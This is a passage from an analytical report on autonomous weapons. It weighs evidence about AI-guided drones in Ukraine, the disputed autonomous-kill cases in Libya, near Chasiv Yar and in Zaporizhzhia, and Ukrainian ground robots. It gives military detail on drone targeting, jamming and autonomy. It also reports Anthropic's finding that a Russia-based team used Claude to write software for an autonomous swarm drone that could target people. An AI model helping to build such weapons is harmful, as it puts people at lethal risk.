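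The reported improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. The improvement is therefore roughly fivefold or more for a novice, but may be less than double for an expert. CSIS's summary, "three to four times more likely", fits only if the original success rate was near 20 percent.

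The apparent benefit of locking on also depends on which flights are counted. If jamming brings down a drone before the pilot finds a target, the mission has failed, but it may not count as a failed *lock*. Pilots who lock on have already got past many of the problems that ruin ordinary missions, so comparing all ordinary flights with only the locked ones would exaggerate the benefit. It is unclear from the interviews which comparison people had in mind.

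Finally, a drone can hit a tank without destroying it. Operators expect the drone to land within what they call a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably strike the tank but not necessarily where the armour is thinnest. I expect a large improvement from software that removes both the jamming and the lag, and the direction of the CSIS finding is very plausible, but I trust its exact percentages less.

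### What makers claim and what units report

Ukrainian companies mostly sell guidance as a module that fits many kinds of drone. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module was in serial production, that dozens of drone manufacturers were installing it and that units were using it at the front. ZIR System claims that its software finds targets by itself and can identify targets including infantry, artillery, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. CSIS adds that crews can upload a mission for the drone to find and destroy targets within a set zone without any communication. A drone that did this would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. But CSIS also says the company is still pursuing full autonomy, and the test flight it mentions was a test of navigation.

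*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (Euromaidan Press, April 2026) cites an anonymous officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, who said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could spot, including tanks in open fields. In the same article, the founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. That figure is the software's confidence in its own label, so it doesn't contradict the officer's complaint about vehicles the software never labelled.

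The Hornet is the best evidence of routine, large-scale use. Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the drone, and Ukrainian units have flown it since spring 2025. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 in three months, or roughly 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. These claims come from a single unnamed source, but other reporting also describes heavy use. For example, Trench Art reports that the 1st Azov Corps has sent Hornets against supply trucks in the Donetsk region, on roads where jamming is heavy.

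"AI guidance and targeting" could describe a drone that attacks on its own or one that helps an operator choose targets. The Janes reference work that Rozouvan cites credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", which suggests that it needs no operator. In Shumlianskyi's account, the software identifies objects and labels them on the operator's screen, and the operator decides which one to attack. His account relies heavily on Russian examinations of wreckage, which are better evidence of a drone's components than of the operator's role. Still, labels on a screen would be pointless without an operator, and footage from the same corps supports his account. benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025), a second-hand summary of analysis by the German newspaper Bild, describes green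 boxes around potential targets in the pilots' video.

The Hornet can most likely do more by itself than its crews usually have it do. Some reports of its behaviour are hard to interpret. Shumlianskyi mentions misses where the automatic dive did not account for small obstacles, and cases where a Hornet switched targets and attacked infantry. In those cases, an operator may have changed the target or the lock may have slipped, and it is impossible to tell which from the wreckage.

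Russian statements about the Hornet are weak evidence of how much it decides for itself. *An Expert Explained How American Hornet Drones Are Guided* (Feshchuk, 2026), from the state broadcaster Vesti, reported the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin's claim in July 2026 that the Americans had left the choice and destruction of targets entirely to program code, which might pick out a civilian bus. By October, according to Lenta.ru's *The Myth of "Smart AI" in the Ukrainian Hornet Drone Dispelled* (2026), he was saying that the Hornet used preset algorithms for navigation and recognition instead of "smart AI". The first statement suggests more autonomy than the second, although a preset algorithm can also pick a target, as the Harpy's does. Kuzyakin offered no evidence about who approves a Hornet's strikes, and Russian state media have an obvious interest in portraying the drone as indiscriminate.

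The change is clearer in Ukraine's long-range drones. The Lyutyi reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. When CSIS studied it, the drone flew much of its route by itself, but operators handled the final approach mainly by hand. One operator described a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages for a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the defence ministry was describing a switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. Even so, a refinery is a fixed target that people choose long before the drone takes off.

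### The Lancet and other Russian drones

The Lancet, Russia's best-known loitering munition, divides the work between operator and machine in a similar way. The operator picks a target on video and marks it, and newer versions can stay locked on to it through the dive. ZALA, the manufacturer, presented a tube-launched successor on Russian television in 2023 and said that it could find targets and coordinate with others of its kind. That is the manufacturer's claim, and there is much less public evidence of crews using it that way in combat.

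Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russian drones are increasingly able to pursue a target but that an operator still has to determine what the target is. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, which the institute published a year earlier, likewise described drones on both sides as needing an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. The founder of Lancelot Systems says the AI in ZALA's munitions keeps getting better. He has reason to stress the threat because he sells a competing product to the other side, but his company has also collected data from the munitions.

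Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that another Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. If so, the V2U is an autonomous weapon, but outsiders know little about how often Russian crews let it choose targets, because Russia has published little about its military AI since 2022.

### Drones that attack other drones

Russia sends hundreds of attack drones at Ukraine in a single night, many of them Shaheds, an Iranian design. Shooting them down with expensive missiles is unsustainable, as Kostiuk and colleagues explain, so Ukraine has turned to interceptors, cheap drones that ram an incoming drone or explode beside it. Most interceptors work much like the strike drones. A pilot flies the interceptor towards the incoming drone and marks it as the target, and the software then steers the interceptor after it. The software matters even more here than against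 targets on the ground, because both aircraft are moving fast and a slight delay in the video can make the pilot miss. Euromaidan Press reports that both armies already field such interceptors.

A few designs leave more decisions to the drone. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor intended to detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. People would supervise it and write its rules of engagement beforehand, as with Phalanx in automatic mode. This description of the design doesn't establish how often crews let Octopus work this way. When CSIS interviewed The Fourth Law, the company was still planning sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench and launch themselves at incoming FPVs.

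| | Typical strike drone | Interceptor with a pilot | Octopus, as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the type of target?** | Commanders and the pilot | Commanders and the pilot | Designers and commanders, by rules they write beforehand |
| **Who picks the individual target?** | The pilot, sometimes with prompts from software | The pilot, often with help from radar | The interceptor's software |
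| **Who approves the strike?** | The pilot, by locking on | The pilot, by locking on | Nobody, for each interception |
| **Can a person stop it?** | Yes, until the link fails | Yes, until the link fails | A supervisor can, if there is time and a working link |
| **How large an area and time?** | The software follows one object, for a few hundred metres and some seconds | The software follows one aircraft, for a short chase | The airspace near the defended site, for a short flight |

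Hawley's argument for automatic operation during mass attacks also applies to interceptors. Attack drones carry no crew, so a mistaken interception will often destroy only a drone. The Patriot shootdowns are still a reason for caution, because many friendly drones and sometimes crewed aircraft fly over Ukraine. An interceptor that can't distinguish these from enemy drones needs either a person to check its targets or airspace clear of friendly aircraft.

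Some interceptors can do other jobs. A US Army officer quoted by Janes says the newer Bumblebee can destroy a hostile drone in the air or follow it back to its launch point to identify the operator. The arguments for intercepting drones automatically don't carry over to attacking the people who operate them.

### Drones that work in groups

In most attacks, each drone has its own pilot. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that Ukraine also uses small groups of drones that run software from the American startup Swarmer and decide among themselves which attacks first and when. It describes such swarms as a battlefield staple. CSIS had earlier found only small-scale experiments with swarms, and in February 2026 Kostiuk and colleagues still described limited teaming between people and machines rather than large autonomous swarms.

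Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a swarm. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes swarm drones as relying on AI to communicate with one another, find targets and divide up tasks. A group of drones that only works out the order of attack does some of this. The commander also delegates less to such a group than it might seem, because the commander still chooses the targets, such as three trucks. If the commander chooses only a stretch of road, the drones have to find the trucks themselves, which makes the group an autonomous weapon regardless of its size.

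### Has routine practice moved since 2024?

CSIS judged, from evidence up to about the end of 2024, that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". By autonomy it meant the ability to achieve goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. That definition is demanding enough to exclude a drone that could only find trucks on one straight road, even though such a drone would still be an autonomous weapon.

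Terminal guidance, then a promising novelty, has since become ordinary equipment, and software now often points out the targets as well. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By August 2026, its forces were using more than 70 different AI systems to strike targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, and the ministry wanted computer vision and AI on every frontline drone.

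There is much less evidence that pilots have stopped choosing among those targets. The ministry maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on selection and engagement. It would probably say so even if it weren't true, since its foreign backers care whether a human decides, but independent interviews also suggest that one does. In April 2026, Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that weapons combining navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot didn't yet exist. One interviewee, a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, gave a slightly different account that has held up better. He said both sides already had the capability but weren't using it widely, and he expected adoption to grow over the next 18 months.

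Reports from the second half of 2026 describe more independence, though often in their headlines. In October, *"Found It, Struck It. Now Without an Operator"*, a Radio Svoboda report by Martyshchenko and Kuzakov, quoted a soldier who said that the AI could detect a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not even see, and put a square around it. The system he described still prompts a person by marking the target on a screen. RBC-Ukraine's *A Year Until War Without People?* (2026) reported that President Zelensky warned the same month that AI could take over battlefield decisions within months, which suggests that he didn't think it had happened yet.

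However, there are reports of individual cases in which drones attacked on their own. *Ukrainian AI Drone Kills Russians After Deciding to Attack by Itself* (Sizov, 2026) relays a developer's account of a "Terminator" trial in which drones attacked without an operator. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports on a strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Even if both accounts are right, one trial and one strike don't show that such attacks are routine, but they do mean that the CSIS judgement now needs qualification.

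Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but she doesn't say that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Russia has also begun sending jet-powered attack drones in daylight, when they are easier to shoot down. Analysts she cites think the purpose is to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

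## Has a weapon with no human control killed anyone?

Landmines have killed people for more than a century without anyone choosing the victim, so in the broadest sense the answer is yes. According to Hawley, a Patriot battery also killed Nathan White in 2003 without anyone knowingly approving the launch. The narrower claim that makes headlines is that a drone searched for a target by itself, attacked when nobody could intervene, and killed someone. This has probably happened in Ukraine, but nobody has proved it in any of the three best-known cases.

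To prove that a weapon with no human control killed someone, an investigator has to establish that a particular drone made the attack, that its software picked the target, and that someone died as a result. In Libya, UN investigators established little more than that the drone was in the country. For a Ukrainian trial in 2024, the account of what the software did comes from one man, who inferred the deaths from bodies that other drones found later. In Zaporizhzhia, three people certainly died, but it is unclear how much the drone decided.

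### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives on its target. Its maker, STM, advertised both manual and autonomous operation. In Libya's civil war, Turkey backed the Tripoli government against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that Kargu-2s had reached the government's side.

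The famous passage describes the government's offensive in the spring of 2020. The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It said these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Journalists noticed the passage about two months later, and some reported that it might describe the first time a drone had hunted down people on its own.

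The wording supports much less than that. Because of the "or", any given convoy may have been hit by an ordinary armed drone flown by a crew on the ground. "Remotely engaged" also fits a piloted attack at least as well as an autonomous one. The panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike. It mentioned "significant casualties" nearby in the text, but the phrase seems to refer to Haftar's air-defence vehicles.

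The panel describes the operating mode more specifically but doesn't explain how it knew. The passage mentions no crew testimony, flight log or recovered software, and the description could be of what the product was built to do instead of how Libyan or Turkish crews used it. A drone can also finish an attack without a data link after an operator has marked the target, as many drones in Ukraine do. The word "find" suggests more independence than that, but one word is weak evidence that a weapon with no human control had killed someone for the first time.

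STM denied the claim. In June 2021, its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He would know how the drone worked when it left the factory, but he also had export sales to protect, and his denial is hard to reconcile with STM's advertising. Both sides may have been partly right, since the drone could have recognised and followed objects by itself while its crews still approved each attack.

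There is therefore good evidence that the drone was in Libya, and it was likely used against retreating forces, but the claim that it killed anyone autonomously is speculation. To settle the matter, investigators would need to know which software version STM delivered and the settings for a particular flight, and they would need to link a death to that flight. None of this information is public after six years.

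### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist made the Ukrainian case public on 10 June 2026 in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. The article's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. The "first time" in the headline implies that the magazine did not count Libya.

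Kokhanovskyy described a trial with ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in eastern Ukraine. The drones flew to a set area at the front and switched on what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software looked for targets and attacked whatever it found. Nobody received video from the drones or could call them back. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

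If this is accurate, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons by almost any definition, including those that require machine learning and human targets. Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI has killed people at its sole discretion. But the evidence is one man's account, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed the trial and is unlikely to. Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about it, and officials at the same event said that humans make the final decision.

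It is unclear how close Kokhanovskyy was to the trial. Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the drones as his and says that his company has not repeated the trial. *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that his present company took no part, although he says he has first-hand knowledge. He might have watched the trial, supplied it or heard about it from colleagues, and the reliability of his account depends heavily on which.

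The date of the trial is also imprecise. New Scientist puts it two years before its June 2026 report, Small Wars Journal says around the middle of 2024, and other accounts say only 2024. Without an exact date, nobody can compare the story with records of who died at that part of the front.

The evidence that the quadcopters killed anyone is the weakest part of the account. They sent back no video, so nobody watched them hit anyone. The piloted drones found bodies and a wrecked truck in an area where both armies were also using artillery, mines and other drones. It would be reasonable to conclude that the quadcopters were responsible if somebody had filmed the same ground shortly before and seen the soldiers alive, but no published account mentions such footage. Nobody has publicly explained what the rest of the ten drones hit, if anything.

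Later retellings make the result sound more certain. Kokhanovskyy referred to a "couple" of soldiers, but Niles's article reports two dead soldiers, and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports "at least two combatants". Neither article cites a new witness.

There are still good reasons to take the story seriously. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and gains from a reputation for advanced technology, but he told the story at an event held by his own government's embassy, and it embarrassed that government. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans drones from choosing human targets by themselves in the last stage of an attack. The trial he described was also technically simple, and engineers could probably have built the software in 2024. Software that attacks anything resembling a person or a truck within a fixed area doesn't need to tell Russians from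 Ukrainians or soldiers from civilians, because the people who choose the area have assumed that everyone in it is an enemy. Such software would have been very dangerous to any Ukrainian patrol or civilian who entered the area.

It is less clear why the attack was not repeated. One academic told New Scientist that this suggests drones work better with people in control. The ban on such attacks or fear of hitting friendly troops would explain it equally well. Ukrainian officials were reportedly discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules, which they would have little reason to do if the method had failed.

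The trial more likely than not happened roughly as Kokhanovskyy described, but the deaths are less certain. Video of the area before and after the trial, together with the ten drones' mission files, would resolve most of the doubt about both. The unit that ran the trial is the most likely to have kept them. Russian records of soldiers killed at that place and time could also support his account, although they would not identify the weapon.

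### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. A New York Times investigation published on 24 August attributed the attack to an experimental AI system. The investigation relied on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage.

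The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia launches in large numbers. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that ordinary Molniyas carry only basic terminal guidance, which cannot recognise objects or search for a target on its own. The case therefore depends on what the investigators found inside these particular drones.

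Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists that evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, small commercial modules that cost a few hundred dollars and are made for robots and cameras. The data on one module was unencrypted, so they could see stored terrain images for navigation and code for the kinds of objects the system had learned to recognise and attack.

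The missing antennas and the radio silence together are strong evidence that no pilot was steering the drones by radio. A drone that only received commands would also be silent, but it could hardly receive them without an antenna. A pilot could still have steered the drones without radio, through a fibre-optic cable, so the investigators would also have had to rule that out. Meduza adds that the drones came in waves, but this is much weaker evidence because an army can also launch piloted or preprogrammed drones in waves.

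The code is the best evidence that the software selected targets, but it is not clear which drone it came from. Meduza writes that officials said the unencrypted module was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that experts had found the modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Ukrainian officials showed the American reporters two wrecks with the modules inside, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. If the code came from a similar drone, it is still good evidence of what the model could do, but it applies to the fatal flight only if both drones had the same software.

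The drone probably didn't choose the three people it killed. According to The Insider, operators had directed it to a specific petrol station, where the software was to pick the final target, and developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching a tank. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, says that it crashed into a wall. The deaths therefore resulted from a navigation error during an attack on something else, and a human pilot could have made the same error.

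How much the software was supposed to choose is also debatable. If the target was the petrol station, the operators chose it, and the software only picked the spot to hit, as some anti-ship missiles pick which part of a ship to hit. If the target was an individual tank, the software chose it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but this leaves out their choice of station. The drone had far less freedom than the quadcopters in Kokhanovskyy's account, which could attack anything they found in an area. It still fits the definition of an autonomous weapon if it could pick one of several tanks, or any other object it had learned to attack, without further human input.

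Press headlines vary more than the evidence does. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) presents the autonomy as a fact, whereas the Norwegian headline attributes the claim to Ukraine. The Norwegian version is more careful, because Ukrainians handled nearly all of the technical evidence and Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as uncontrolled. However, Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing drones that select their own targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

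Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports a Russian response to the investigation. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its own, denied selling them in Russia and said it could not track every device that resellers passed on. Its confirmation supports the identification of the hardware but does not show who chose the target.

The drone probably flew its last stretch without an operator, and its software was probably searching for a target. If the module from the fatal drone survived and recorded what the camera detected, an independent laboratory could use it to resolve much of the uncertainty. Investigators would also need to document who had held the module since July. Russia's mission file would show whether the crew had set a particular tank as the target or left that choice to the software.

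### A possible earlier attack

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told The New York Times that Zaporizhzhia was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. CSIS itself describes a possible earlier case, from May 2025. Seven V2Us, the Russian drones that Ukrainian intelligence said could select their own targets, reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as evidence of autonomous target selection and group decision-making, but gives no death toll.

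CSIS's own timeline makes that interpretation doubtful. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-network modems, which suggest at least some contact with an operator. Only those from October and November had no communication equipment. The drones in May were older than either group, so they may well have had modems too, and an operator could have seen the vehicles on video and redirected the drones. The later V2Us are much better evidence that Russia has fielded a drone that can attack without a pilot, but they still need to be tied to a particular death.

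### Was it the weapon in Anthropic's report?

In September 2026, about three weeks after the Zaporizhzhia investigation, the AI company Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who had misused its Claude models. The report describes a small Russia-based team that used Claude to write software for a swarm of autonomous FPV attack drones. The two stories are easy to connect. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article, for instance, links its mention of the three deaths to a Guardian briefing whose headline is about the Anthropic report.

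They almost certainly concern different weapons. Anthropic's account of the case mentions neither the Molniya nor Zaporizhzhia. The team was designing a swarm of FPV drones, whereas the Molniya is a fixed-wing aircraft already in mass production. The team repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region for its demonstration strikes. It had tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that the team ever flew an armed drone or that an army used one.

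The dates make a connection even less likely. Anthropic says the project started in mid-May 2026. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and investigators had found similar wreckage even before the July attack. The team would have had to go from its first code to a working weapon, and then supply it to Russian units, in a few weeks.

The developers claimed to have funding from several Russian state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify this and assessed them as freelancers, not part of the Russian state. The claim makes shared code or suppliers conceivable, but there is no public evidence of either.

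The Anthropic case is still useful because it provides direct evidence of what the developers wanted their weapon to do, which wreckage rarely does. Anthropic could see their work as they did it. The developers designed the software to choose targets, with "person" as one category, and to order a detonation without human approval. They also used combat footage from the internet to train it to tell enemy equipment from friendly equipment. The case isn't evidence that the weapon would have worked, and Anthropic banned the accounts. On the scale from proposal to routine use, the project was an unfinished prototype.

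### The five questions

The answers for Libya depend on whom one believes, and those for the other two cases assume that the published accounts are right.

| | Kargu-2 in Libya | Quadcopters near Chasiv Yar | Drone in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the type of target?** | The users, before launch or during the flight | The developers and the people running the trial, who allowed anything the software could detect | The developers, by training the software on objects such as propane tanks |
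| **Who picks the individual target?** | The drone, on the UN panel's description; the operator, according to STM | The drone | Operators picked the petrol station; the software was to pick the tank |
| **Who approves the strike?** | Nobody after launch, on the panel's description; the operator, according to STM | Nobody, after launch | Nobody, after launch |
| **Can a person stop it?** | Only with a working link | No | No |
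| **How large an area and time?** | Unknown | A set area at the front, of unpublished size, for at most one battery charge | The petrol station and its surroundings, at the end of the flight |

The quadcopters were the most independent, and their case has the least physical evidence. If investigators recovered any parts, nobody has published the results.

### Why wreckage and video rarely settle the question

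Whether a drone acted independently depends on what happened in the seconds or minutes before impact, especially whether somebody gave an order. It is hard to prove from debris that nobody did, because the crater is the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

Investigators can learn most from parts that limit what the weapon could have done. If a drone has no radio and no cable, nobody steered it at the end, but this does not show that its software chose the target. Somebody may have loaded the coordinates of a particular building before launch, as armies have done with cruise missiles for decades.

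An onboard computer is even more ambiguous evidence, because the same Jetson Orin module can handle navigation, terminal guidance or an independent search for targets. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found one in a Russian S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile in August 2026, but its presence doesn't establish that the missile picks its own targets. CSIS also describes a reconnaissance version of the Molniya that has both a more powerful computer and a satellite link to its operators.

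Software is better evidence than hardware. A list of objects that a program can recognise, along with an instruction to attack them, shows that the drone could select a target. A log of what it detected and what it did next could show that it did so on a particular flight. A successful attack tends to destroy the drone's computer, so investigators usually get the best data from drones that crashed or failed to explode, and have to assume that the successful ones worked the same way. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes an intercepted drone that the Ukrainian specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov examined and found could locate and attack targets on its own. His finding is good evidence about that model, but the drone he examined had not killed anyone.

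Software updates weaken this kind of inference further, because two drones with identical parts may run different software if a crew installed a new version on one of them that morning. One may also have its search function switched off.

Bystander video has a different weakness: it shows a drone's path but not its controls. CSIS gives the example of a Russian Lancet that reportedly hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, apparently with the help of AI in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the Lancet's manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. They may be right, but they were judging by flying style, which will become a less reliable guide as software is made to fly more like people.

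Footage from the drone itself would be more useful, but there may be none. A drone without a link sends no video back, and any recording on board may be destroyed with it. Small Wars Journal points out that such attacks may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations of the laws of war harder to verify and easier to deny. Even a surviving video with a targeting box around a truck would not show whether a pilot had placed the box, accepted the software's suggestion, or played no part.

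Jamming produces even harder cases. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, loses the link, and the drone hits a different truck. The software may have lost the first truck and locked onto something similar by mistake, or its designers may have programmed it to look for another target. The result would be the same and the pilot would be out of contact either way, but only in the second case was the drone built to choose a new target. In practice, it is often impossible to verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says it is impossible without qualification, which is too strong because a recovered memory chip might contain the answer.

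Witnesses can fill some of these gaps, though most have a stake in the answer. Manufacturers tend to exaggerate autonomy when they advertise and play it down when someone accuses their product of killing people. Governments are more willing to describe autonomy in an enemy's weapons than in their own. Kokhanovskyy's story has some credibility because it goes against his government's position.

The strongest evidence would combine the attacking drone's log with radio recordings from the same flight and testimony from the crew that launched it. Ukraine could already supply part of this for Zaporizhzhia by letting a foreign laboratory copy the data from the recovered modules. The crew's mission file is in Russia, and the equivalent records for the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar are in Ukraine.

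## Do any robots fight alongside soldiers without being steered?

No publicly known robot moves and fights with a unit of soldiers while deciding for itself when to fire. The drones near Chasiv Yar and in Zaporizhzhia may have chosen their own targets, but they were expendable munitions that flew off alone. Armed forces use the term robot "teammate" for a reusable ground vehicle, aircraft or boat that works with people and does part of the fighting.

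The roles of machines in military command are "shifting from tools to teammates", as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, put it. They want armies to treat robots more as they treat subordinates under mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves others to work out how to carry it out. Taken literally, this is a demanding test. A soldier told to cover a road picks a position, watches, and decides when to fire within the rules. Hepworth and colleagues think that machines can meet some principles of mission command only in some contexts, and they illustrate their idea with an invented scenario, not a system in service. They also distinguish a machine's ability to direct its own movement from its ability to sense, identify and engage targets. A robot can have a great deal of the first ability and none of the second.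 (Whether it could share an action with soldiers in the moral sense is a separate question.)

### Who drives and fires Ukraine's ground robots

People remotely steer nearly all of Ukraine's ground robots, which carry ammunition, food and water to the front and bring wounded soldiers back. The robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Most were probably deliveries, since defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* show 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January, or about 22,500 over three months at that rate. By November, the monthly total had reached 31,769.

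Specialists check the missions that units log, so the totals are fairly reliable, but they don't measure how often robots shoot. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* describes August's missions as including combat tasks, but the ministry's figure for that month, 25,136, covers only supply and evacuation.

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those that survived returned behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS reports that people operated the machines manually by remote control, so people both drove the robots and fired the guns. The assault kept soldiers out of the line of fire, but they still made the decisions. The defenders may not have been able to tell that people were in control.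 CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw only drones and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered.

President Zelensky later announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties, and that the defenders had surrendered. He called it a first, although Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade had claimed something very similar in July 2025. The Decoder names seven models of robot that took part and compares the operation with the one near Lyptsi, but doesn't say who drove the robots or fired their weapons. People were very likely in control this time too, because somebody had to recognise the surrender and stop shooting. This is an inference, and testimony from the operators would be much better evidence.

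An even larger robot assault may have taken place in November 2026, but the evidence comes from Russian Telegram channels. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays their claim that Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions in the Donetsk region. Two reportedly had automatic grenade launchers, 18 had a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival. The Russian sources said their troops repelled the attack, so they had a reason to exaggerate its size. Defense Express contrasts the "remotely operated weapon carriers" with the eight explosive robots, but this is weak evidence that the eight steered themselves, because the contrast seems to be between robots that shoot and robots that blow themselves up.

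According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies build guidance and recognition modules that fit both drones and the gun turrets on ground robots. Such a module could mark a target for the robot's operator, as it does for a drone pilot, and engineers could connect it to the trigger so that the software fires the gun. There is no good public evidence that any Ukrainian unit lets a ground robot fire this way in an assault.

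### Robots that drive themselves

Steering is harder to automate on the ground than in the air. A drone has little to hit once it is above the trees, while a ground robot has to cope with mud, craters, wire and wreckage. UNITED24 Media published a photograph of soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand along a road in the Donetsk region in November 2026. When CSIS studied the subject about two years earlier, Ukrainian companies had barely begun to apply autonomous navigation to ground vehicles.

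Remote control also has serious weaknesses. When Russia tested the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, in Syria in 2018, operators repeatedly lost contact with it, twice for as long as an hour and a half. Ukrainian robots often depend on Starlink satellite connections, and a robot that loses its connection and stops on an exposed road is an easy target.

In November 2026, a regiment of Ukraine's Khartiia Corps reported that a robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres under battlefield conditions without human intervention. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* explains that soldiers first scanned the route with a laser sensor to make a 3D model of the terrain. The robot then followed the route, using cameras and other sensors to recognise its surroundings and detect obstacles. The regiment says this frees operators to watch for mines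 and Russian drones. The method suits supply and evacuation routes, which soldiers can scan beforehand. It is much less useful for advancing into enemy-held ground, and shelling can make even a recent scan out of date.

*AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports that the manufacturer Tencore, whose robots drove the route for Ukraine's Achilles brigade, also claims a world first. In an interview published three weeks earlier, the company said only that its first combat mission, in the summer, was "maybe" the world's first. If that date is right, the mission came before the Khartiia drive. Both claims rest on the word of people who want to promote the technology, but they are plausible because current software can easily follow a mapped route. Both are about driving, and a "combat mission" can be a delivery under fire, so neither claim is evidence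 that a robot chose when to shoot.

### Wingmen that fly themselves and wait for orders

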